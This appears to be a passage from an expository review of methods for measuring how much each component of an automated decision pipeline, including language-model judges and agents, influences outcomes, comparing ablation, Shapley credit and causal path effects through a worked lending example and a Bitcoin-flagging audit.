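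CAIR's text distance is also a problem when the outputs are decisions, because two refusal letters can differ in most of their wording and an approval can differ from a refusal by one word. A lender should replace FOC with a count of the decisions that changed.

### Replacing a choice with a realistic alternative

A contrary output is deliberately extreme, so an engineer may find it more useful to know what would have happened if someone had made a different but realistic choice.

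Chowdhury, Magdon-Ismail and Yener took this approach early on. In *Quantifying contribution and propagation of error* (2019), they studied pipelines that classify images in three steps: extracting features, transforming them and learning to classify. To measure a step's contribution, they forced the pipeline to use each available algorithm for that step in turn, and optimised everything else around it:

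error contribution of step *i* = (average of the lowest errors with each algorithm in step *i*) − (lowest error of the whole pipeline).

Feature extraction contributed the most across four medical and materials-science datasets. But each step had only two algorithms, and the best pipeline used one of them, so the formula reduces to half the gap between the better and the worse algorithm. For feature extraction, the choice was between a pre-trained neural network and a hand-designed measure of texture. If the choice had been between two similar neural networks, the same step could have appeared unimportant.

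*A Framework for Assessing AI Agent Decisions and Outcomes in AutoML Pipelines* (Du, Ahlawat and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents that build machine-learning models. It covers 45 alternative decisions, 15 at each of three stages, on five datasets. For each alternative, the method re-runs only the later stages which that decision affects and records the change in the model's final performance.

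The changes ranged from a loss of 4.9% to a gain of 8.3%. Choosing a different type of model had an average effect of 2.7%, compared with 1.5% for feature engineering and 0.7% for data preprocessing. These figures need caution because the paper states that its implementation used rules with added noise and simulated the performance of the alternatives. When Du and colleagues repeated the analysis 500 times, the order of the stages stayed the same, but the averages became 3.6%, 2.8% and 2.4%. The effect of model selection fell from almost four times that of preprocessing to one and a half times. The study usefully illustrates the procedure but is weak evidence about how much each stage matters.

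### The answer depends on the replacement

The most serious objection to this view is that an analyst can get almost any answer by choosing the replacement. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, give an example from a filter that their own group built to screen the inputs of AI agents for hidden attacks. Early stages handle the clear cases and send the borderline ones, 7,453 out of 25,000 in the test, to a classifier called the arbitrator.

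The researchers switched off the arbitrator in three ways, all of which an engineer could reasonably call an ablation:

- Allowing the borderline inputs to continue changed 674 decisions.
- Leaving them unresolved, which normally means that the filter blocks them, changed 135.
- Following the filter's own procedure for an unavailable arbitrator changed 12.

Most of the 674 cases had little to do with the arbitrator's judgment. The ablation also disabled a separate rule that blocks unresolved reviews, because inputs that continued were no longer "under review".

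Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş recommend keeping the component in place and making it always return the same verdict. When the arbitrator always answered "malicious", 12 decisions changed, and when it always answered "benign", 140 changed. Together, these are the 152 decisions that any arbitrator in that position could affect. All 152 inputs were attacks, so even a perfect classifier could not have done better than one that always answered "malicious".

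Improving the arbitrator confirmed this. When the researchers repaired a fault that had left it worse than chance, the filter as a whole became very slightly less accurate. Putting a much stronger classifier in the same position changed only 16 decisions. Putting that classifier in an earlier stage, which helps determine which inputs reach the arbitrator, changed 1,015 decisions. A component's place in the workflow can therefore matter more than its quality, as the mapping view holds, but the researchers had to replace components to measure how much more.

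The lender can use the same check. Fixing the judge's verdict at "no objection" changes 70 decisions and fixing it at "objection" changes 830, so replacing the judge could change at most 900. The rule refuses the other 100 applications whatever the verdict.

The choice of replacement does not always matter so much. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş assembled a second filter from public classifiers. About half of its borderline inputs were attacks, and the arbitrator could release most of the borderline inputs. Removing the arbitrator changed 1,288 or 2,253 decisions, and fixing its verdict changed 721 or 1,288. But readers cannot tell how much the choice matters in a given case unless the analyst states the replacement. The researchers also reviewed 19 layered defences. Sixteen had been evaluated by removing or isolating components to measure their contributions, and only one came with a full explanation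 of what happened to a removed stage's inputs.

Besides fixing the null policy in advance, an analyst should therefore justify it by what the organisation would do without the component, and report how the estimated influence changes under other reasonable null policies.

### Inputs that the pipeline never meets

Removing a component can also give later components an input they have never had to process. If an analyst deletes the summary that one agent normally writes, the next agent receives a blank. The measured influence of the summary then includes the next agent's strange behaviour in response to the blank.

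*The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower bound on the size of this problem for teams of language-model agents. Suppose that a later agent reads an earlier agent's message word for word, and that the earlier agent would have sent the null message without intervention with probability *p*. The distance between what the later agent normally reads and what it reads during the ablation is then at least 1 − *p*, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the earlier agent would never send the null message, the distance is 1. Repeating the experiment does not reduce the resulting bias, because every repetition contains the same unnatural input.

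This is a minor concern for the lender's judge because it returns "no objection" for 850 of 1,000 applications, so the software routinely handles that output. Hiding the fraud score from the judge is more doubtful. If the judge has never processed a file without a score, the score's absence may itself have caused some of the 60 remaining objections or made some of the others disappear.

Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by replacing a message only with others that the same agent could have written. They sample several alternatives from the agent, run the pipeline to the end with each one, and compare its result with the average result of the others.

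Sampling, however, measures the effect of one message compared with the agent's other likely messages, rather than the effect of having the agent at all. If the lender's judge objects to a certain application every time it runs, all the sampled alternatives will be objections too, and the measured effect will be zero even if the judge was the only reason for the refusal. An applicant who wants to know why she was refused therefore needs the null policy, despite its risk of unfamiliar inputs. Sampling is better suited to an engineer who wants to improve the agent's messages.

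### Components that hide each other

Replacing one component at a time can miss influence when another component does the same job. Switching off the lender's rule frees 20 applicants and switching off the judge frees 70, for a total of 90, but switching off both frees all 170. Both components flagged the other 80, so switching off only one doesn't free them.

A later component can also hide a change in an earlier one by ignoring its output. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* (Alzahrani, 2026) demonstrated this with an investment agent in a simulated market. A detector estimates whether the market is rising, stagnant or in crisis, a generator produces scenarios of future returns, and an allocator chooses the portfolio. The detector performed poorly, missing most crises when market swings were most extreme. Yet giving the generator perfect information about the state of the market did not detectably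 improve the agent's returns relative to their volatility.

The generator was the obstacle. Even with perfect information, its scenarios preserved only 29% of the true difference in average returns between a rising market and a crisis. When Alzahrani bypassed the generator and gave the allocator scenarios from clean historical data, performance improved substantially. The detector might matter a great deal with a better generator, but the experiment could not show this. Alzahrani therefore labels the result "unresolved" when a perfect replacement brings no gain, and treats only a gain as evidence about where the system was losing value.

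The same caution applies to retrieval, because even a perfect retriever will seem to have no influence if the generator doesn't use what it receives. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) examined 2,588 cases in which small models had the right passage and still failed. Depending on the model, between 61% and 100% of the failed answers had no meaningful overlap with the passage.

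Analysts can uncover hidden influence by replacing components in combination, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten components make 45 pairs and can be switched on or off in 1,024 ways. The effects of single replacements can also add up to too much instead of too little. If the lender refused only the 80 applications that both the rule and the judge flagged, switching off either one would reverse all 80 refusals. Adding the two results would give 160 refusals, twice as many as the lender made.

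## The view that influence is a share to be divided among components

On the view that influence is a share, the lender's refusals are a joint product of the components, and measuring influence means dividing that product fairly among them. The effects of switching off components one at a time cannot serve as the shares, because they can add up to more or less than the total.

The case for this view is that a component's effect depends on which other components are running. The judge adds 150 refusals if the rule is off but only 70 if the rule is on. Both figures are correct, but a test that switches off only the judge leaves the rule on, so it measures only the 70. An analyst who has no reason to prefer one figure can average the judge's added effect over all combinations of the other components. The result is the judge's Shapley value, or credit, named after Lloyd Shapley, who devised it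 in 1953 to divide a group's gains among its members.

Dividing influence into shares is most useful when there is something to allocate. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) suggests using credit to split a computing budget among AI agents, to set prices when the agents belong to different providers, and to find agents that contribute nothing of their own. It subtracts each agent's running cost before assigning credit, so a good but expensive agent gets less.

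### The formula and its properties

The credit of component *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every combination *S* of the other components, including the empty one. There are *n* components in all, and |S| is the number in *S*. The value v(S) is the number of outcome events, here refusals, when the components in *S* run and null policies stand in for the rest. The last bracket is therefore what component *i* adds when it joins *S*.

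The fraction weights each set *S* by the share of orders in which exactly the members of *S* are switched on before component *i*. There are n! possible orders for *n* components, and |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! of them meet this condition. The formula therefore calculates how much component *i* adds when it is switched on, averaged over all orders.

Shapley proved that only this formula has all four of the following properties:

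- The credits sum to the total, which is the difference between the full pipeline and one with every component switched off.
- Two components that add the same amount to every combination get equal credit.
- A component that never changes anything gets none.
- Credits are additive, so a component's credit for two sets of refusals is the sum of its credits for each set.

Additivity is the least obvious of these properties. It lets the lender count refusals by calculating credit for each application and adding up the results. But Datta, Sen and Zick, who studied the inputs of models, found it hard to justify in their setting. They preferred monotonicity, which requires that if a component adds at least as much to every combination in one system as in another, its credit in the first must be at least as high. Monotonicity and the first two properties together also determine the Shapley value,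 so people who reject additivity can still accept that formula.

### The lender's refusals

With two components there are only two orders:

| Order of switching on | Rule adds | Judge adds |
|---|---|---|
| Rule, then judge | 100 | 70 |
| Judge, then rule | 20 | 150 |
| Average (credit) | 60 | 110 |

The credits sum to 170, as they must. Counting application by application gives the same result. The rule gets full credit for the 20 applications that only it flagged, the judge gets full credit for the 70 that only the judge flagged, and each gets half credit for the 80 that both flagged. The rule's total is therefore 20 + 40 = 60, and the judge's is 70 + 40 = 110.

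This shortcut works for any pipeline in which one objection is enough to cause a rejection. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) proves it for the checklists language-model judges use to grade outputs, where an output must pass every check. If an output fails several checks, those checks split the credit for rejecting it equally, and an analyst can calculate all the credits in one pass through the records.

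The rule's share of the refusals now has three possible values:

| Measure | Rule | Judge | Rule's figure as a share of 170 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added last | 20 | 70 | 12% |
| Credit | 60 | 110 | 35% |
| Alone | 100 | 150 | 59% |

All three figures are defensible. The 12% is the right figure for a manager considering switching off the rule and keeping the judge. The 59% is the share of current refusals that the rule would produce alone. But only the credits can serve as a division, because the two components' figures sum to 53% of the refusals when each is added last and to 147% when each works alone. A lender that wanted to play down its rule could truthfully report 12%, and a critic could truthfully report 59%, so a percentage means little unless the measure is stated.

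### From a model's inputs to whole components

*Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (Datta, Sen and Zick, 2016) applied the Shapley value to automated decisions about people, to measure how much each input to a model, such as age or income, affected its decisions. The basic test replaces an input with a random value drawn from the population. In one example, a removals firm uses a classifier that accepts 20% of female applicants. Randomising the gender field changes nothing, but randomising weight-lifting ability raises the number of women accepted. The classifier therefore relies on that ability and not on gender, although the two are correlated.

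Changing one input often has no effect on the outcome, even when that input matters. If a classifier accepts only people who are both old and rich, a young person on a low income stays rejected when an analyst changes only their age or only their income. In one test by Datta and colleagues, no single input had any influence on how a model classified the income of more than half of the 19,537 people. They therefore changed inputs in groups and averaged the results with the Shapley value, which political scientists already used to measure voting power. Voting power can differ from the number of votes held. California, for example, has more votes than Pennsylvania in a US presidential election but is less likely to decide the result.

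Only two changes are needed to apply the method to components instead of inputs. The components become the players, and null policies replace the random values. *ShapleyPipe* (Chang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) does this for the steps that prepare data for a model, such as filling in missing values and rescaling numbers. Its null policy is a step that leaves the data unchanged.

The order of steps matters in data preparation, but the formula's v(S) depends only on which components run. On one dataset, the same three steps gave 74.3% accuracy in one order and 71.7% in another. Chang and colleagues therefore calculate a separate value for each position in the pipeline, holding the earlier steps fixed and averaging over the possible later ones. These values no longer sum to a total, but that does not matter for choosing the next step. Across 18 datasets, the pipelines they built this way averaged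 83.5% accuracy, compared with 80.6% for the leading earlier method.

Researchers have since applied the idea to language-model agents. In *Who's the MVP?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided an agent into modules for planning, reasoning, acting and reflecting, and tested all 16 combinations. Their null policy runs a module on a small, weak model instead of removing it, so a module's credit measures the gain from using a better model in that module. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) uses credit as a reward when training a team of agents, and reports an average improvement of 14% over other multi-agent methods on four benchmarks. This is good evidence that credit is a useful training signal, but a reward can improve a team without accurately measuring each agent's contribution.

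### Negative credit and random components

A component can also make an outcome less likely. Suppose a judge flags an application and a gate always cancels the flag. The judge adds one refusal if it is added before the gate and none if it is added after, which averages to a credit of +1/2. The gate changes nothing if it is added first and removes one refusal if it is added second, so its credit is −1/2. The credits sum to zero, which is correct because the pipeline approves the applicant. Ablating the judge would not change the outcome, so it would not reveal the conflict between the two components.

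Positive and negative credits can cancel in an average over many cases. Chaughule and colleagues therefore report credit separately for different groups, since a component may catch real offenders in one group and raise false alarms in another. For example, in *Hierarchical Channel Stacking*, Shoaib, Borigi and colleagues (2026) describe a detector of AI-generated images that combines evidence from an early, a middle and a late stage of a neural network. The late stage contributed most to the verdict "fake" for fakes from one family of image generators, while the early stage contributed most for another family. The middle stage contributed less and could even count slightly against that verdict.

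The same detector shows why a component's performance by itself is a poor guide to its value in combination with others. The middle stage scored highest of the three by itself, with 80.3 out of 100 on a measure of accuracy. But the best pair was the early and late stages, which together scored 84.7.

Because a language-model judge may change its verdict between runs, Chaughule and colleagues define the value of a combination for a single case *x* as a probability:

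vₓ(S) = E[ Y_A(x; do(cⱼ = νⱼ for every j not in S)) ],

where E is the average over the components' randomness. Suppose that the rule always flags an application and the judge flags it in three runs out of five. The rule's value alone is 1, the judge's is 0.6, and together they have a value of 1. The rule's credit is (1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.7 and the judge's is (0.6 + 0)/2 = 0.3. A single trace would have suggested either an equal split or full credit for the rule, depending on which run the lender happened to record.

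To estimate these probabilities, Chaughule and colleagues ran the judge five times on each case. They gathered the evidence for each case only once, so every combination was tested on the same file. The resulting credit therefore excludes any influence the evidence-gathering stage had.

Some credits follow from the design of the pipeline alone. If a lender refuses an application only when the rule and the judge both reject it, the two must get equal credit, however good or bad either is. Chaughule and colleagues recommend identifying such results before running the experiment, so that nobody presents a 50-50 split as a discovery about the model.

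### The cost of averaging

A pipeline with *n* components has 2ⁿ combinations to run, which means 4 for the lender, 8 for three components, and more than a million for 20. Each combination must be run on every case, and several times per case if a component is random. For the data-preparation problem, with 25 possible steps and six positions, Chang and colleagues estimated that computing exact values would take about 1,170 years at a minute per test.

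The usual remedy is to draw some orders at random, rather than try them all, and average what each component adds. If switching on a component can never prevent the outcome, then by a standard statistical bound about 740 random orders are enough to estimate a component's credit for one case to within 0.05 of the true value, with a probability of at least 95%, however many components there are. With 20 components, this takes at most about 15,000 runs instead of a million. The analyst needs four times as many if switching on a component can sometimes prevent the outcome. Chang and colleagues cut their problem to about 9,000 tests by sampling and by choosing a type of step before choosing the step itself.

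Averaging may not be worth even this reduced amount of computation. In *Agents that Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) ranked the agents in teams of four to six by Shapley value and by the effect of changing one agent at a time. The two rankings were fairly similar, with average correlations between 0.66 and 0.82 depending on the type of change, and changing one agent at a time used 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens. The rankings agreed most when the team had an indispensable member, such as the only agent that wrote code.

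Changing one agent at a time matched the Shapley ranking much less well when agents duplicated each other. In one office-work team, two agents had the same role and the second added nothing, so this test gave most of the agents almost no importance. Its correlation with the Shapley ranking fell to between 0.10 and 0.50. Dividing credit is supposed to solve the problem of overlap, so the test that needs less computation is least reliable where an analyst most needs the Shapley values.

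Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, found that the ranking from removing one agent at a time agreed only moderately with the exact ranking (a correlation of 0.575), even in a team of three agents that answered medical questions independently. Single removals took four runs per case, and the exact calculation took seven. For a pipeline this small, an analyst may as well calculate the exact values.

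### Whether a single share exists

Sceptics accept the arithmetic but deny that it reveals a single correct share for any component. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, point out that Shapley's proof singles out one formula for a given function *v*, but analysts must choose *v*. Different ways of switching off an input produce different Shapley values for the same model and the same person. In a diabetes model that ignored seven of its ten inputs, one common method still assigned those seven some credit because it used correlations in the data to fill in missing inputs. Another method, which replaced each missing input with a fixed baseline, correctly assigned them none.

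The choice of null policy can change the credits in a pipeline in the same way. Suppose again that a missing verdict counts as an objection, so the lender refuses everyone when the judge is off. Switching on the judge then removes 850 refusals if the rule is off and 830 if it is on, so the judge's credit for refusals is −840, while the rule's is +10. The judge now counts as the main source of approvals rather than refusals, although every applicant received the same decision as before.

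A defender can reply that these numbers are answers to different questions, and that choosing among them is much easier once the analyst says what the answer is for. Lu and colleagues provide some evidence from their search for the agent whose prompt was most worth improving. The average success rate was 44.2% when they chose the agent by Shapley values based on removing agents, and 49.1% when they used Shapley values based on improving prompts. Testing one improved prompt at a time, without averaging over combinations, reached 48.0%, so matching the replacement to the planned change mattered more than the averaging. A defender who replies this way can justify using a share for a stated purpose, but concedes that no share holds for every purpose.

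A component's share also depends on what counts as one component. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of three factors multiplied together, all of which must be present for the result to be . If the three are treated equally, each gets a third of the credit. If an analyst first divides the credit equally between the third factor and the product of the other two, and then splits the product's half, the first two factors get a quarter each and the third gets half. The same problem arises when analysts pass credit back through a chain of models.

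For the lender, the difficulty is whether to count the fraud model. The split of 60 and 110 takes its score as given. Suppose instead that the analyst can switch off the fraud model too, in which case the rule never fires and the judge flags 60 applications. The lender's own figures then give these results:

| What the analyst counts as a component | Fraud model | Rule | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
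| Rule and judge | Not counted | 60 | 110 |
| Fraud model, rule and judge | 68.3 | 23.3 | 78.3 |
| Fraud model and rule as one, and judge | 105 together | | 65 |

Each row sums to 170, apart from rounding. The judge's share falls from 65% to 46% and then to 38%, and in the last row it is no longer the larger of the two. A vendor that supplied the judge would prefer that row, and Shapley's four properties do not rule it out. An organisation should therefore settle its list of components before calculating credit, just as it fixes the null policies. An auditor should check whether another reasonable list would change the ranking.

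Another objection is that the averages include combinations that never occur. The lender always runs both components, so the figures of 100 and 150 describe pipelines it does not operate. Chaughule and colleagues found a rule that earned credit for cancelling flags that a gate had already cancelled in every recorded case. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) argues that this is a basic flaw in using Shapley values to explain models, because Shapley's games allow every combination of players, but some combinations of inputs should not count. As a result, an irrelevant input can receive credit and a relevant one can receive none. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) also advises against the method except in narrow settings where the result has a clear interpretation.

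These criticisms concern inputs and have less force for components. Every applicant has an age, but the lender could run its judge without the rule, so v(S) for that combination describes a pipeline it could operate. The criticisms keep their force where a component is indispensable. For example, a system may not run at all without the agent that coordinates a team. Some researchers give such a combination a value of zero, but as Lu and colleagues note, this confuses an agent's contribution to the task with its role in keeping the system running.

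One response is to leave out the unsuitable orders. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) drops the requirement that equal roles get equal credit, so that analysts can favour the orders that fit what they know about causes. For the lender, an analyst might allow only orders in which the fraud model comes before the two components that read its score. The rule and the judge then get 60 and 110 again. The fraud model gets nothing, because its score refuses nobody until another component reads it, even though the rule would never flag anyone without that score. Restricting the orders removes some odd combinations, but which orders to allow is another choice that can decide the answer.

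Influence is even harder to divide among components in tightly connected systems. *Software Engineering Challenges of Deep Learning* (2018) describes the principle "Changing Anything Changes Everything", from work by Sculley and colleagues on the hidden maintenance costs of machine learning. Models depend on each other's signals, and other systems may use a model's output without its developers knowing. *Machine Learning Systems for Intelligent Services in the IoT* (2020), summarising the same work, adds that small changes can spread through a system unnoticed. If the lender's marketing department also used the fraud score to decide whom to invite to apply, switching off the fraud model would change who the 1,000 applicants were, and rerunning the existing applications would not reveal this.

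Credit can still describe such a system at one moment, if the analyst can rerun all the parts that matter, but it does not reliably predict the effects of a change. If the lender retrained its fraud model, the credits of the rule and the judge could both change even though nobody had touched either. Deleting a component can also make the credits out of date. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* gives an example in which either of two checks is safe to delete, but deleting both leaves only one check to catch a certain faulty output. It therefore recommends recalculating the credits after every change.

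## The view that influence must be followed along each path

The lender's judge received credit for 110 of the 170 refusals. But when the lender hid the fraud score from the judge, the judge's objections fell from 150 to 60. Much of the influence credited to the judge may therefore come from the score.

On the path view, an analyst starts with a signal, such as the fraud model's score, and works out how much of its effect on the decision passes through each component that reads it. This is useful because a component can pass on influence without adding any of its own. Suppose a judge always repeated what the score implied and no rule used the score. Switching off the judge would reverse every refusal, so the judge would look decisive, even though the fraud model had in effect made every decision. A lender that added the judge for a second opinion would not get one. This is a real risk, since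 Chaughule and colleagues found that language-model judges often changed their verdicts when only the score changed.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

The standard definitions come from Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001). One of his examples is sex discrimination in hiring. An applicant's sex may affect an employer's decision directly, and it may also affect the decision indirectly, through her qualifications. In a ruling that Pearl quotes, a US court asked about the direct effect: whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race or sex "and everything else had been the same".

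Suppose that a signal changes from x* to x. Z(x) is the output that a component in between, called the mediator, produces when the signal is x, and Y(x, Z) is the outcome. With E as the average over cases, the three effects are:

- Total effect: TE = E[Y(x, Z(x))] − E[Y(x*, Z(x*))]. The signal changes for everything that reads it.
- Natural direct effect: NDE = E[Y(x, Z(x*))] − E[Y(x*, Z(x*))]. The signal changes, but the mediator's output stays as it was before the change.
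- Natural indirect effect: NIE = E[Y(x*, Z(x))] − E[Y(x*, Z(x*))]. The signal stays the same for everything else, but the mediator's output becomes what it would have been after the change.

"Natural" means the mediator keeps the output it would have produced for that case. A controlled direct effect instead fixes the mediator at one output for every case, and the result depends on which output the analyst picks. If the lender fixed the judge at "no objection", showing the score to the rule would add 100 refusals. If it fixed the judge at "objection", the score would add none, because the lender would already be refusing everyone.

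Pearl points out that natural effects answer practical questions about whom to inform. A firm may want to know what a decision would achieve if it hid the decision from a competitor. A lender may want to know what effect its fraud score would have if the judge never saw it.

### Showing each reader a different score

Natural effects are hard to measure in people. In another of Pearl's examples, a drug causes headaches, so patients take aspirin, which may change how well the drug works. To measure the drug's natural direct effect, a researcher would have to give each treated patient the amount of aspirin that patient would have taken without the drug. Randomising patients into two groups does not show what that amount is for each patient, because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated.

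Researchers therefore rely on strong assumptions to estimate these effects. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* lists four. There must be no unobserved common cause of the treatment and the mediator, of the treatment and the outcome, or of the mediator and the outcome. The treatment must also not change anything that affects both the mediator and the outcome. Some versions of the theory replace this last assumption with a "cross-world" assumption that the mediator's value under one treatment is independent of the outcome under another. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) notes that researchers can neither guarantee this by randomising nor prove it false.

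An analyst who can re-run the pipeline avoids the difficulty. The analyst keeps each application file fixed and runs the judge on it twice, once with the score and once without. The analyst does the same with the rule, combines each verdict with each rule output, and counts the refusals for each of the four combinations. As Chaughule and colleagues point out, this computes the mixed cases directly, so the assumptions are unnecessary.

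Yoon and Kim applied the same idea to their customer-service agent. They replaced the outputs of the modules before the router with those of a stronger model. In one run the router produced a new output from this better input, and in the other it kept its original output. Letting the router's output change lowered the failure index by an average of 1.01 across 500 tasks, so much of the benefit of better early stages depended on that change.

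### The lender's fraud score

For the lender, the change in the signal is from a hidden score to a visible one. The rule never objects without a score, which leaves four combinations:

| Who reads the score | Rule objects | Judge objects | Both object | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Rule only | 100 | 60 | 10 | 150 |
| Judge only | 0 | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| Both | 100 | 150 | 80 | 170 |

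With the judge as the mediator, the effects are:

TE = 170 − 60 = 110

NDE = 150 − 60 = 90

NIE = 150 − 60 = 90.

The direct and indirect effects sum to 180, which is 70 more than the total effect. The reason is that the score often leads the rule and the judge to object to the same applicants. Of the 100 applicants whom the rule flags, the judge objects to only 10 without the score but to 80 with it. For the additional 70, the score can cause a refusal through either component, so both effects count them. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives a formula for this difference, known as the mediated interaction:

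170 − 150 − 150 + 60 = −70.

The interaction can also be positive. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Mackenzie, in which a drug activates a protein and the two attack a disease together. Neither works without the other, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero even though the drug cures people. Something similar would happen if the lender refused only the applicants that both components flagged. The score's total effect would be 80 refusals, but its direct effect would be 10 and its indirect effect zero.

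An analyst can make the parts sum to the total by measuring the second path after opening the first. If the rule already has the score, showing it to the judge as well raises refusals from 150 to 170, which is an effect of 20 instead of 90:

| Order | Effect through the rule | Effect through the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Rule sees the score first | 90 | 20 |
| Judge sees the score first | 20 | 90 |
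| Average | 55 | 55 |

Each row sums to 110, but the judge's path carries 18% of the score's effect in the first row and 82% in the second. Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues (2014), in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, explain that the choice means assigning the whole interaction to one path or the other, and is often somewhat arbitrary. The average is a Shapley value for paths instead of components. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) develops this idea by crediting each connection in a causal graph so that the credits sum to the total.

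The choice is less arbitrary when the analyst has a particular question. A lender considering whether to hide the score from the judge needs the figure of 20, because the rule would still refuse the other 70 applicants. A lender that wants to know how closely the judge follows the score needs the figure of 90, because it includes the judge's responses that the rule would otherwise mask.

### Tracing a vendor's score back to the original data

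Following paths can also help when an upstream signal is hard to interpret. Telling an applicant that a vendor's fraud score counted against her explains little, because she does not know what went into it. The lender may not know either, if the vendor keeps its model private.

Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2022), in *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values*, propose a way to pass credit back from one model to the one before it. They compare the applicant with a baseline applicant and divide the difference between their final scores among the inputs to the last model. If one of these inputs is itself a model's output, they divide its credit among that model's own inputs:

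credit of an original input = its credit within the vendor's model × (credit of the vendor's score in the lender's model ÷ difference in the vendor's score).

Suppose a lender's final risk score is 30 points higher for the applicant than for the baseline applicant. In the lender's model, 20 of these points come from the vendor's fraud score and 10 from income. The fraud score is 0.5 higher for the applicant, and in the vendor's model, 0.4 of that comes from a recent change of address and 0.1 from a new bank account. The change of address therefore gets 0.4 × 20/0.5 = 16 points and the new account gets 4. With the 10 points for income, the credits still sum to 30. Chen, Lundberg and Lee repeat the calculation with many baseline applicants and average the results, because a single baseline can bias the result.

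The researchers tested the method on a dataset about home-equity credit lines. They trained one model to produce a fraud score and another to produce a credit score, then fed both scores into a simulated bank's model. Explaining the bank's model alone showed only that both scores were very important. Tracing that importance back to the applicant's data showed that the fraud score relied heavily on how long ago the applicant had opened their oldest account, and the credit score on how recently they had missed payments.

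Each company can do its part of the calculation without revealing its model. The bank tells the vendor how much credit the vendor's score received, and the vendor returns the credit for each original input. But the companies have to cooperate and use the same baseline applicants, and a vendor may refuse unless its contract requires it.

The results are also approximate. Chen, Lundberg and Lee acknowledge that their method is biased compared with exact Shapley values, and suggest that exact methods or simpler models may be better for high-stakes decisions. But those alternatives may be impossible when separate companies own the models. An approximate explanation in terms of missed payments is probably more useful to an applicant than an exact one in terms of a secret score, provided the lender says it is approximate.

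### Signals that take a side route

A path calculation can only separate the paths the analyst knows about. Suppose an AI agent gathers the documents in each application's file after seeing the fraud score, and looks harder for problems when the score is high. Hiding the score from the judge would not remove all of its influence, because the judge would still read a file that the score had shaped. Some of the 60 objections that remained might then be due to the score, and the lender would underestimate how much the judge depended on it.

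Chaughule and colleagues found such a route in their Bitcoin pipeline. After they hid the scores from the judge, a statistical test could still distinguish high-score from low-score cases by the form of the evidence, such as how many searches the investigating agent made and whether it ran out of steps. The test scored 0.80 on a scale where guessing gives about 0.5, compared with 0.49 when they shuffled the labels.

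Written reasons can carry a signal too. Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026), in *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, asked chains of three language-model agents whether voters should recall 32 Taiwanese officials. They showed the first agent ten social-media comments that mostly favoured recall. On a scale from −1 to +1, the comments moved its opinion by 0.171 towards recall. The third agent never saw the comments, but its opinion moved by 0.078.

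Most of this influence seems to have passed through the agents' written explanations. When agents shared only their opinions and confidence levels, the later agents' average drift towards recall fell from 0.097 to 0.021. A reader of the explanations would probably have missed the influence, because only 4.9% of the first agent's reasons repeated a claim from the comments. The study covers one political topic, so the effect may differ in size in lending, but it shows that a source can still influence later agents after it is removed from their prompts.

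An analyst who knows about a side route can include it in the experiment. In the lender's case, the analyst would run the document-gathering agent again without the score and give the judge the new file. Pearl defines path-specific effects in this general way, by choosing whether each connection carries the changed signal or the original one. He also shows that some of these effects cannot be determined from observational data, even when there are no hidden common causes. Being able to re-run a pipeline therefore becomes more valuable as the paths become more complicated.

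### Too many paths

The number of paths grows quickly with the number of components. With two mediators, the first of which can affect the second, a signal can reach the decision by four paths: through neither mediator, through only the first, through only the second, or through both. Each further mediator that all the earlier ones can affect doubles the number, so ten mediators make 1,024 paths. Daniel and colleagues found 24 ways to divide a total effect among four paths, one for each order of opening them. Three mediators make eight paths, which can be opened in 40,320 orders.

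If the fraud score reached the judge only through another agent's summary, all of the influence on that path would pass through both the summary and the judge. *Scaling Causal Mediation for Complex Systems* (2025) notes that mediators in series therefore have the same indirect effect, so adding their effects would count that influence twice.

One solution is to group the paths. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, simulated a clinician and an AI assistant treating a patient with sepsis. In one case the treatment failed, but it would have had an 82% chance of success if the clinician had overridden one of the AI's recommendations. The researchers split the effect of that choice into the part that came through later decisions (45.6%) and the part that came through the patient's condition (54.4%). They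 then used the Shapley value to divide the first part between the clinician and the AI. This is easier to understand than a long list of paths, though it does not show which later decision mattered.

Another option is to measure each connection separately and multiply the results along a path. *QUIVER* (2026) did this for a system in which one component rewrites a query and a later one composes the answer. The predicted change in the answer was 0.356 for each unit of change in the rewritten query, and the measured change was 0.366. Interactions were negligible in that system, so an analyst would not need to test every combination. The lender could not safely rely on this method, because its interaction of −70 refusals is nearly two-thirds the size of the score's total effect.

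## Do the measures agree? An audit of a pipeline that flags Bitcoin transactions

In the lender example, switching off the judge would reverse 70 refusals, the judge's credit is 110, and the fraud score's effect through the judge is anywhere from 20 to 90. But that example is invented, and two of its components overlap heavily. Chaughule and colleagues applied the same three methods (per-case causation, Shapley credit and path effects) to a pipeline that flags suspicious Bitcoin transactions, so their audit helps to show how much the choice of measure matters in practice.

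The measures agreed that a fixed rule mattered most. It produced nearly all the flags, while the language-model judge, which cites regulations to justify its verdicts, had little effect on them. The measures disagreed about a component that would have cancelled a flag if another component had not already done so.

### The pipeline and the cases

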